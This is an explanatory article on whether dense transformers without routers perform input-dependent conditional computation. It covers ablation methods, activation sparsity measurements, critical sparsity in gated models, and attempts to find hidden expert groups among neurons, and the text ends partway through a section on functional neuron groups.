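# Uneven computation in dense transformers that have no router

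## What conditional computation means in a network without a router

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. A *dense* transformer uses every weight for every token. Other designs contain a router, a small trained component that picks which parts of the network process each token. Networks with routers are the standard example of *conditional computation*, which *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) defines as activating only some units of a network, depending on the input. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to selecting tokens and whole layers.

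A dense transformer has no router, but it may still behave in part as if it had one. Many of the numbers it computes for a token could be zero or too small to matter, and which ones are negligible could change from token to token. This is an empirical question that can't be answered by observing the hardware, because the arithmetic is the same either way.

### The parts of a dense transformer

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture in the form that suits this question best. The network first turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long. That vector is the start of the token's *residual stream*. Every layer then has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Each block reads the stream, computes a vector of the same length,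 and adds it back in:

- stream after attention = stream before + sum of the attention heads' outputs
- stream after MLP = stream after attention + MLP output

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Because the stream is a sum and the output matrix is linear, the logits are also a sum, with a term for each head and each MLP block (normalization steps complicate this a little). Each term measures how much that part contributed directly. But later blocks take the output of earlier blocks as input, so a part with a small term can still have large effects through the blocks after it.

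The MLP block divides further into neurons. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its own input weights, sums the result, and passes the sum through an activation function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the dense 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model family that Google released in 2026, has 60 layers with 21,504 neurons each. The model therefore computes about 1.3 million neurons for every token.

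Conditional computation in a network without a router depends heavily on the activation function. The older choice, ReLU, is max(0, z), which turns every negative number into an exact zero, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. Newer models mostly use gated linear units (GLUs). Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, including SwiGLU. Each SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights, which produce two sums, a and b, and its activation is Swish(a) · b. Swish(z), also called SiLU, is z times a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. With size and computation held equal, SwiGLU lowered the error on held-out text (log-perplexity) from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

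A GLU computes both sums in full for every neuron and then scales one by the other, so its "gate" skips no work. Swish also produces no exact zeros, except at z = 0 or by rounding. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that current models therefore have no strictly zero activations, though many are small enough to count as zero in effect. Researchers have to choose how small an activation must be to count as zero, which they did not have to do with ReLU.

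Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by a constant, gives a score for each position. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values, after a further matrix multiplication, to the residual stream. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing, and many heads instead put most of their weight on an uninformative position, called an attention sink. During generation, the software stores the keys and values of past tokens in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for each new token. A layer that does nothing for the prediction at one token may still write keys and values there that later tokens depend on, so skipping the layer at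 that token can affect later predictions.

### Networks that do have a router

A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP block with many separate sub-networks, called experts. The router that chooses among them is usually one matrix multiplication. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) writes it as s = Wx + b, where x is the token's vector and s holds one score per expert. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs using weights derived from the scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in that paper, 8 of 128 experts run in each layer, so each token uses 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. Attention, the embeddings, the router itself and any "shared" expert still run for every token, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains.

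A router can also vary how much computation each token receives. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) gives each routed block a router that assigns every token a single score. The top-scoring tokens go through the block, and the rest continue along the residual stream unchanged. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) instead places a small router after every block except the last to determine whether each token's computation continues. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (Cowsik, He and Gromov, 2025) has the most flexible of the three designs, with routers that can send a token through any sequence of modules. Researchers have also added routers to models trained without them.

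What all of these share is a record. Cowsik and colleagues point out that one can study the routing decisions separately from the activations, because the decisions exist as objects of their own. In a dense network there is nothing to look up. (The record has its limits too, since an expert that ran may have contributed next to nothing.)

Dense models and mixtures of experts differ in computation per token, as the Gemma family shows. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement lists the dense model beside a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*, the mixture uses 3.8 billion parameters for each token, about an eighth as many as the dense model.

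These figures are for *nominal* computation, the arithmetic that the hardware performs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it for a dense transformer at 2N + 2LTd operations per token, where N is the number of weights outside the embeddings, L the number of layers, T the length of the context and d the width of the attention output, normally equal to the width of the stream. The estimate does not depend on what the text says. For the dense Gemma model, the first term alone is roughly 60 billion operations for both the comma and the digit. *Effective* computation is the part of nominal computation that the output depends on. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between what inference nominally executes and what a prediction requires. The amount of effective computation is defined only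 once someone chooses how much change in the output to tolerate and what to put in place of the parts removed.

### A layer of four neurons

In a toy example of this distinction, the stream has only two numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the MLP block consists of four ReLU neurons. Input A is (3, 1) and input B is (1, 3).

| Neuron | Sum before ReLU | Output vector | Activation on A | Activation on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
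| 1 | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ − 2x₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | x₂ − x₁ | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | x₂ − 2x₁ | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

On A the block outputs 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1), and on B it outputs 2·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 0) = (1, 2). Each input requires sixteen multiplications, eight on the way in and eight on the way out, and four comparisons with zero. Around A the block computes (x₁ − x₂, x₁ − 2x₂), and neurons 3 and 4 contribute nothing. Around B it computes (x₂ − 2x₁, x₂ − x₁), and neurons 1 and 2 contribute nothing. The block therefore contains two smaller networks, and the signs of four sums determine which one it applies.

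This saves less work than it seems to, at least here. A program with no advance knowledge must do all eight incoming multiplications to find out which neurons are at zero, so it can skip only the four outgoing multiplications that involve a zero. Deeper networks offer more room for savings. In *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation*, Koyuncu (2023) shows that for any ReLU network that gives the desired outputs on a finite set of inputs, there is a second network, with explicit if–else branches, that gives the same outputs using at most p + 4ω operations per input. Here p is the number of input coordinates and ω is the number of active weights, meaning nonzero weights between neurons that each receive at least one nonzero input. The second network uses the nonzero outputs of each layer to determine which neurons in the next layer receive any nonzero input, and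 skips the others.

Koyuncu uses this to show that a network can recall one of n memorized input-output pairs in on the order of log n operations, while the best known network without branches needs about √n. So a dense network can, in a precise sense, contain a conditional one. But the theorem requires exact zeros, and it counts operations, not running time. Koyuncu also remarks that multiplying by a matrix with a random half of its entries set to zero is likely to be as hard as multiplying by a full one.

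### Three claims that need separate evidence

Statements such as "the model uses only a tenth of its neurons on this token" tend to conflate three claims: that contributions are uneven, that the unevenness depends on the input, and that the unused part can be removed. The toy block is a simplification because all three hold in it.

*Unevenness* is the weakest claim. It means that some parts of the network add more to the output than others, which is almost certainly true. A network in which the same few blocks contributed most of the output for every text would be very uneven but not conditional.

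*Input dependence* means that the important parts of the network change with the input. This is often false at the scale where people look for it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified, for each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, the attention heads and MLP blocks that were among the most important in at least half of 1,000 examples. Across five models, removing a task's own set usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, which shows that computation is uneven. But removing *another* task's set did nearly as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of scoring importance and 5.4 under a second. Mostly the same MLP blocks mattered for every task. At the level of individual neurons, however, removing a task's own set did far more damage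 than removing another task's. Even within a task, though, the shared set typically covered only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for a single example. If dense models route implicitly, they probably do so below the level of heads and blocks.

*Removability* is the claim that matters for making a model faster, and small contributions do not guarantee it. If Swish replaces ReLU in the toy block, the activations on input A become 1.76, 0.73, −0.24 and −0.03, and the output is (1.73, 0.49). Neurons 3 and 4 still look nearly idle, but deleting them changes the output to (1.76, 0.73), making the second number almost 50% larger. Removability can also be per-input or permanent. Deleting neurons 3 and 4 from the ReLU block does not change the output on A, but it reduces the output on B to (0, 0). A neuron that is zero on every input can be removed permanently, but it is simply unused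 and is not evidence of routing.

### Testing a claim of implicit routing

Evidence for conditional computation in a network without a router should include a comparison across inputs, an ablation, a control and a stated measure of the damage the ablation causes. Many published claims lack at least one of these.

The comparison across inputs has to show that the set of important parts changes with something about the content. Sparsity alone does not show this. Dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, leaves a different sub-network running each time, but *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* calls it "unconditional" computation because the choice of units does not depend on the data.

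*Ablation* tests whether part of a network affects the output, rather than merely correlating with it, by replacing what the part produces with something uninformative. The result depends heavily on the replacement. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another, random input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement not only deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but may also "spoof" later layers by giving them a value that suggests a different input or is unlike anything in training. Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage on average. When the small model GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right name, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 11.1 per cent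 as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation, which means that most of the damage measured by those two methods came from spoofing.

Zero ablation is sometimes the right choice. In the toy block, neuron 3 has a mean activation of 1 over the two inputs, so mean ablation on input A moves the output from (2, 1) to (2, 2). That change looks like damage from removing the neuron, but the neuron was contributing nothing on input A. Zero is the appropriate replacement for testing whether a program could skip a part, because a skipped part adds nothing to the stream. A well-chosen constant is fairer for testing which information the output depends on.

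The control answers the objection that removing a large enough piece of any network will hurt it. Li and Subramani remove a random set, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks, and define necessity as

(accuracy after random removal − accuracy after chosen removal) / accuracy of the intact model.

If a model scores 80 per cent intact, 70 after the random removal and 20 after the chosen one, necessity is the 50-point gap between the two removals divided by 80, or about 0.63. The random control was useful on the Boolean logic task, where the same heads and blocks turned up across many examples, yet removing them was little worse than removing others at random. A random control can also test a choice of what to skip. When Raposo and colleagues routed tokens at random, the model did much worse than an ordinary transformer.

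Accuracy is the most common measure of the damage from ablation, but it misses changes that leave the top choice the same. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after ablation 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first token is still the most likely, so accuracy doesn't change. Kervadec and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. In this example it is 0.2. They found that aggressive pruning often keeps the most likely token but flattens the rest of the distribution. They also distinguish between keeping only the chosen parts, which tests whether those parts are sufficient for the output, and removing only those parts, which tests whether they are necessary. The parts with the largest contributions were often not sufficient.

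The most direct attempt to demonstrate implicit routing in a dense transformer also requires that the route stay the same when only the wording changes. In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) trained dense models of 44 to 612 million parameters on small prediction problems. Each problem gave some example pairs and a query, and a hidden property of the data, which the models were not told, determined which of four standard statistical methods would fit best. They inferred the route from which method's answer was closest to the model's own. In the 306-million-parameter model, the inferred route followed the hidden property in 86 per cent of matched swaps and stayed the same under 95 per cent of harmless format changes.

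Zhang and Ma then copied part of the middle-layer residual stream from one problem into another that called for a different method. The answer switched to the source problem's method in 73.8 per cent of cases, with 96.7 per cent of answer quality intact. Copies from random or mismatched problems were far less selective. This is good evidence of input dependence on a synthetic benchmark, and they do not extend it to pretrained language models. It is not evidence of removability, because the intervention edits a direction in the residual stream, and Zhang and Ma did not measure whether the neurons and heads behind the other three methods are idle while one method is in use.

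## Measuring which neurons a token uses

Idle neurons are easiest to identify in ReLU models, where a neuron that is idle on a token has an activation of exactly zero. A layer's *activation sparsity* on a token is the fraction of its neurons whose activation is zero. A neuron's *firing frequency* is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero.

Activation sparsity doesn't show whether tokens use the same neurons or different ones. Suppose a layer of four neurons processes four tokens, and exactly one neuron is nonzero on each token. Activation sparsity is then 75 per cent on every token. If the same neuron fires all four times, the firing frequencies are 100, 0, 0 and 0 per cent, and the other three neurons can be removed permanently. If a different neuron fires each time, all the frequencies are 25 per cent and every neuron is needed for some token. The average frequency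 is 25 per cent in both cases, since it always equals the average share of nonzero activations, so only the spread of the frequencies can distinguish dead neurons from selective ones.

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured how many MLP neurons are active in trained transformers. In T5-Base, an encoder-decoder text model with 24 MLP blocks of 3,072 neurons each, an average of 2.7 per cent of activations were nonzero, or about 83 neurons per token in each block. The densest block averaged 12.0 per cent and the sparsest 1.1 per cent. A randomly initialized ReLU network starts near 50 per cent, so the sparsity develops in training. T5's percentages were nearly the same on held-out text as on training text. The image classifier ViT-B/16 averaged 6.3 per cent. To get zeros they could count, they replaced ViT's usual smooth activation function, GELU, with ReLU,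 which lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

The firing frequencies come from running T5-Base on 409,600 tokens. In the first encoder layer, a few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, but 93.5 per cent of neurons fired on fewer than 10 per cent. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001 per cent of tokens, or roughly four, and 99 per cent of neurons fired on more than 1 per cent. Other layers were similar. These results rule out the explanation that a small fixed set of neurons does all the computation and the rest never fire.

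When Li and colleagues widened T5's MLP blocks and kept everything else fixed, the model became sparser, meaning that a smaller share of its activations were nonzero, but each token still used more neurons. Deeper models also looked sparser. Many middle layers of a 32-layer T5 had fewer than 1 per cent nonzero activations, and no layer of the shallower models was that sparse. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained small decoder-only models, the type most current language models are. Wider models were again sparser, but the share of neurons used per token showed no clear trend across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers.

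### Dead, rare and selective neurons

Wild and Anderson's main model had six layers of 32,768 neurons. They measured the share of neurons that were nonzero on an average token, the share nonzero anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and the share nonzero anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first share by the third gives roughly how often an average neuron fired, among those that fired at all in the batch.

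| Layer | Used per token (%) | Used per sequence (%) | Used per batch (%) | Average frequency of neurons in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 31 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 3 |

The first and last layers have similar values in the per-token column, but for different reasons. In the first layer, only 13.3 per cent of neurons fire at all across the batch, and each of these fires on nearly a third of tokens. Most of that layer's sparsity therefore comes from neurons that no token in the batch uses. The last layer uses almost all of its neurons across the batch, but each fires rarely, so most of its sparsity comes from different tokens using different neurons.

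Large models can have many dead neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 per cent of neurons never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. Sample size can't explain the contrast with T5, because Li and colleagues used far fewer tokens, and a smaller sample makes more neurons look dead. Architectural details do seem to matter, since the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which unlike the others normalizes the residual stream after each block instead of before, had no dead neurons.

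A neuron that never fires on 20 million tokens may still respond to something very rare, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. Wild and Anderson ran a more practical test of whether a model needs its inactive neurons. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they took every neuron that was zero throughout the current batch, about 30 per cent of the total, and held it at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not differ detectably from a normal run. When they held a random 30 per cent at zero instead, performance collapsed. So by that stage a batch of 8,192 tokens was enough to identify neurons the model could do without, at least in a small model and judging by overall accuracy.

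A low firing frequency doesn't reveal what a neuron responds to. Some neurons in OPT are selective in the plainest possible way. Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that fire at least 95 per cent of the time when one of a few tokens appears, and for which those tokens account for at least 95 per cent of firings. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of these, most of them tied to variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital. Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text and hardly at all to its content. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between firing and position:

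I = (1/T) · Σ [ f(t) · log(f(t)/f) + (1 − f(t)) · log((1 − f(t))/(1 − f)) ]

Here f(t) is the neuron's firing frequency at position t, f is its overall frequency, and the sum runs over all T positions. A neuron that is equally active everywhere scores 0. One that always fires in the first half of the context and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues counted any neuron scoring above 0.05 as positional. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons fire at different positions and together cover the whole context. Their activity depends on the input, but any text of the same length would produce it, so a test for routing by content should compare tokens at similar positions.

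### Gated models have no zeros to count

Counting nonzero activations fails on most current models. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained two gated models of 1.5 billion parameters with 5,632 neurons per layer, one with ReLU in the gate and one with SiLU. The ReLU model averaged 911 nonzero activations per layer on each token, or 16 per cent. In the SiLU model, which produces no exact zeros, all 5,632 were nonzero. The two models had nearly the same cross-entropy on text (2.255 for ReLU and 2.240 for SiLU), so the difference in counts does not reflect a comparable difference in ability.

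The alternative is to set small activations to zero and see how many the model can lose. Szatkowski and colleagues, in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, choose which to remove with a rule called *top-p*. It keeps the fewest activations whose magnitudes add up to at least a fraction p of the total. If the n magnitudes in a layer, from largest to smallest, are m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, then

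- k = the smallest number for which m₁ + … + mₖ ≥ p · (m₁ + … + mₙ)
- sparsity = 1 − k/n

Suppose five neurons have magnitudes 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 10. At p = 0.8, the kept magnitudes must sum to at least 8, so the rule keeps the first two neurons and sparsity is 60 per cent. At p = 0.9, it keeps three, and sparsity is 40 per cent. If all five magnitudes were equal, the rule would keep four neurons at p = 0.8, and sparsity would be 20 per cent. The same p therefore removes more neurons when the activations are more concentrated.

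To find out how much a model tolerates, Szatkowski and colleagues apply one value of p to every layer, run the model on nine benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeat with other values. This gives a curve of accuracy against average sparsity, from which they read off the *critical sparsity*:

critical sparsity = the highest average sparsity at which accuracy ≥ 0.99 × accuracy of the intact model

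A model that scores 70 per cent intact must therefore still score at least 69.3 per cent. The exact rule for choosing which activations to keep matters little. Keeping a fixed number per token gave almost the same curves as top-p, though keeping every activation above a set fraction of the largest one did worse in some settings.

A gated neuron's activation is Swish(a) · b (Gemma uses GELU instead of Swish), and top-p can be applied to the gate Swish(a), the other factor b, or their product. Szatkowski and colleagues also applied it to the vector that the block reads, but this removes coordinates of the input and does not make any neuron idle. The table gives critical sparsity in per cent for pretrained models, and the last column gives it for versions further trained to follow instructions.

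| Model | Product | Gate | Factor b | Block input | Product, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.22 | 22.83 | 32.96 | 28.53 | 49.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.56 | 28.50 | 39.72 | 34.63 | 62.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.46 | 42.05 | 42.03 | 43.03 | 78.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.12 | 53.03 | 42.01 | 50.83 | 84.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.44 | 26.51 | 28.82 | 28.09 | 45.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.58 | 25.52 | 37.14 | 35.91 | 58.07 |
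| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.89 | 28.04 | 30.52 | 37.31 | 61.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 46.54 | 17.16 | 29.20 | 42.01 | 43.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.49 | 25.93 | 35.50 | 40.12 | 52.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.16 | 39.58 | 43.46 | 39.40 | 59.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.98 | 37.25 | 43.05 | 47.89 | 59.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.66 | 48.04 | 52.25 | 47.39 | 69.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.66 | 40.20 | 52.46 | 54.08 | 68.77 |

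In every model, ranking neurons by the product allows the most zeroing. This makes sense because a neuron with a large gate and a tiny b adds little, but a ranking by the gate alone would keep it over neurons that add more. By this measure, the gate is a poor guide to which neurons take part, despite its name.

Critical sparsity generally rises with model size. The rise is steady in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen, whose 3-billion-parameter model has a higher critical sparsity than the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 21,504 neurons per layer, a critical sparsity of 74 per cent leaves about 5,600 of them active for an average token.

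Instruction tuning raised critical sparsity in all three Llama models and in the three larger Gemma models, by up to ten points. It lowered critical sparsity in four of the six Qwen models, including an eleven-point drop in the 3-billion-parameter version. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences as consistent across architectures, but their Qwen results contradict this.

These values are well below the 97 per cent sparsity of T5-Base, but the two figures measure different things. The values for gated models allow a small loss in performance, while T5-Base reaches 97 per cent with no loss and could probably go higher if a small one were allowed. Szatkowski and colleagues also point out that the values for gated models are minimums, because a rule adjusted to each layer might remove more neurons.

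Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in *Prox* using a different method. On each token they kept only the 30 per cent of products with the largest magnitudes, which raised perplexity (the exponential of the average error on running text) by less than 3 per cent in most of the models they tested. The test is an *oracle*, because ranking the products requires computing them all first. It shows how much computation a perfect choice could remove, but it saves none unless the ranking can be predicted with less computation.

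Liu and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the distribution of the products, which in the layers they examined is roughly Laplace, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30 per cent of values by magnitude account for 88 per cent of the sum of squares but only 66 per cent of the sum of magnitudes, which is the sum top-p uses. Whether a few neurons account for most of the activation therefore depends on the choice of sum. Neither sum determines the damage, because each activation scales a different output vector. An activation of 0.5 on an output vector of length 10 adds more to the stream than an activation of 3 on a vector of length 1.

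The critical sparsities in the table correspond only to the first of the two counts. A model could have a critical sparsity of 75 per cent without any selectivity if the same quarter of its neurons had large activations on every token. Showing that a gated model uses its neurons selectively also requires measuring how often each neuron fires, where a neuron counts as firing if top-p keeps it, rather than if its activation is above zero.

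### How sparsity figures mislead

Critical sparsity is based on the average score across nine benchmarks, which can hide a large loss on one of them. If a model scored 70 per cent on every benchmark, a drop of 6.3 points on one would lower the average by 0.7 points, exactly the permitted 1 per cent. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Tasks with higher accuracy tended to tolerate more zeroing, but not reliably. The paper gives exact figures by task for LLaDA-8B, a model with the architecture of Llama 3 8B that generates text by filling in masked tokens over repeated passes. Its critical sparsity was 51 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and 81 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test.

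Benchmark scores can also stay level when the computation changes substantially. The practical version of Liu and colleagues' method estimates which products will be large and computes only those. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 61.5 over six benchmarks with 40 per cent of its MLP computation removed, and 61.4 intact. Some answers probably got worse and others better, but the average doesn't show those changes. It also doesn't show the flattening of the output distribution that Kervadec and colleagues observed under heavy pruning, so a measure such as total variation distance should be reported with it.

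Scores also depend on the scoring procedure. On tasks where the model writes out an answer, Liu and colleagues removed neurons only during generation, so the full network computed the KV cache for the prompt. Such a score does not show that the prompt's tokens could have been processed with fewer neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell more steeply for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B than for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This was mainly because zeroing neurons made the reasoning version's answers longer, until many of them exceeded the length limit.

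Many methods replace top-p with a fixed threshold for each layer, because comparing each activation with a constant takes less computation than sorting them. Liu and colleagues do this in the practical version of their method, choosing the thresholds in advance so that a calibration dataset reaches the target sparsity. The sparsity can differ on other text. In the five-neuron example, a threshold of 1 keeps three neurons. If another token has the same pattern at half the size (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the threshold keeps only two, whereas top-p keeps the same neurons for both tokens because the relative contributions are identical.

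Szatkowski and colleagues argue for avoiding calibration data because of the variation between tasks. Their rule runs without such data, but they find the critical value of p from benchmark scores, so the resulting sparsity still depends on those benchmarks.

Top-p is sensitive to very large outliers. If one neuron has a magnitude of 1,000 and four have a magnitude of 1, top-p at 0.8 keeps only the outlier and reports 80 per cent sparsity, whatever the other four contribute. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such outliers explain some unusually high sparsity in the gates of Gemma 3 27B. In those gates, top-p can remove activations even at p = 1, because the smallest ones are lost to rounding when added to a huge total. A smaller problem with every rule of this type is that zeroing small activations can shift the average of the hidden states (*Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, 2025),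 so some of the measured damage may come from the shift rather than from lost information about the token.

### Selective use without uneven amounts

Even a perfect measurement of which neurons a token uses may not show whether some tokens use more than others. If every token used 100 neurons, but a different 100 each time, the model would be highly selective but would do the same amount of computation for each token. Liu and colleagues' oracle always keeps 30 per cent of the neurons for each token, so it cannot detect a difference in amount. Top-p can, because the number of neurons it keeps, k, varies with the activations, but averaging over tokens hides this variation. Averaging also hides any variation in the T5 results. Li and colleagues caution that activations that are sparse on average may be much denser on certain inputs.

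Cetin and colleagues measured how the number of active neurons varies between tokens in a ReLU model they had trained with a penalty on the size of its activations. The penalty reduced the average number of nonzero activations per layer from 911 to 29, with little change in benchmark accuracy. Over about a million tokens, the highest count in a layer was often more than ten times the layer's average. The tokens with the lowest average counts were largely pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "couldn", after which the next token is easy to guess. Those with the highest included "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". Counts were also far higher at the first few positions of a text, where there is little context.

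Because these zeros are exact, the differences in how many neurons tokens use are real and don't depend on a threshold. Cetin and colleagues interpret them as more computation going to the more informative tokens. That fits the examples, but a prediction may not need every active neuron, and they did not test this by removing active neurons. The penalty may also have produced some of the unevenness, since it adds to the training loss for every active neuron. It also left more than 30 per cent of the neurons dead, so part of this model's sparsity is permanent.

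## Testing whether neurons group into hidden experts

A router in a mixture of experts turns each block of neurons on or off as a unit. A dense layer works similarly only if its neurons fire together in groups, so that a few scores can determine which neurons to compute for a token. Neurons can fire sparsely without firing in groups. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons in 128 groups of 32, and 3 per cent of the neurons fire on each token. If they fire independently, the chance that no neuron in a given group fires is 0.97³², or 38 per cent, so a program has to run about 80 groups to compute every active neuron. If neurons that fire together are in the same group, the roughly 123 active neurons could fit in four groups.

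In the toy block of four ReLU neurons, input A uses neurons 1 and 2, and input B uses neurons 3 and 4. A program can run just one group per input if neurons 1 and 2 form one group and 3 and 4 the other, but it must run both groups every time if 1 is grouped with 3 and 2 with 4. Activation sparsity is 50 per cent with either grouping.

Researchers look for hidden experts by dividing a layer's existing neurons into groups and running only some of the groups, which tests how the model itself is organized. They also train a new mixture of experts to imitate the layer, but this tests only whether some mixture of experts could produce nearly the same outputs.

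### Dividing the existing neurons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, worked with T5 models that they had fine-tuned on particular tasks. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Divide each layer's neurons into groups of 32. One version clusters neurons by their input weights, on the assumption that neurons with similar weights fire on similar inputs. Another uses co-activation. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies their activations on every training input where both fire and adds up the products, then divides the layer so that strongly linked neurons mostly share a group.
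2. Score each group for the current token. A small trained network reads the same vector as the MLP block and predicts the sum of each group's activations.
3. Run the highest-scoring groups and leave out the rest.

Regrouping the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, so any loss comes from step 3. Running 10 to 30 per cent of the neurons preserved over 95 per cent of the original performance. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98 per cent of its performance on two of the tasks with 10 per cent of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30 to 40 per cent to do as well.

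A control with arbitrary groups makes that result weaker evidence for hidden experts than it first appears. The table shows accuracy for T5-Large on sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE), with 20 per cent of neurons running. The arbitrary groups take the neurons in the order the model stores them. The oracle picks the groups whose actual activations have the largest sums.

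| Grouping | Basis for choosing groups | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Arbitrary | Oracle | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation | Oracle | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Arbitrary | Trained network | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | Trained network | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Arbitrary | One random neuron's weights | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Co-activation | One random neuron's weights | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

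With the oracle, arbitrary groups score within two points of co-activation groups on every task. Most of the model's tolerance for running only a fifth of its neurons therefore comes from sparsity rather than hidden experts. Grouping by co-activation matters more when the program has to choose groups in advance, and adds four points on RACE.

The last two rows give the best evidence for real groups. In these rows, each group's score depends on the input weights of a single neuron drawn from it at random. Accuracy on MNLI is 68.5 per cent with co-activation groups, but falls almost to the 33 per cent expected from guessing with arbitrary groups. One neuron's weights therefore provide a good deal of information about when the rest of its co-activation group will matter.

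Some groups ran far more often than others. In T5-Small, with 20 per cent of groups running on each input, some ran on more than 80 per cent of inputs and others on fewer than 10 per cent. The inputs that activated a rarely used group resembled one another, while those that activated an often-used group were much more varied. This suggests that a layer has a general part that is nearly always on and a selective part.

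### Whether a group shares a function

*MoEfication* uses the groups to skip computation. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) instead left T5 unchanged and used the groups only as labels, to test whether neurons with similar functions share a group. They took 576 yes-or-no distinctions, 529 about word senses, 39 about factual relations and 8 about language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each distinction, they found the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer whose activations best predicted the answer. They called a group "functional" if it held more of these neurons than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

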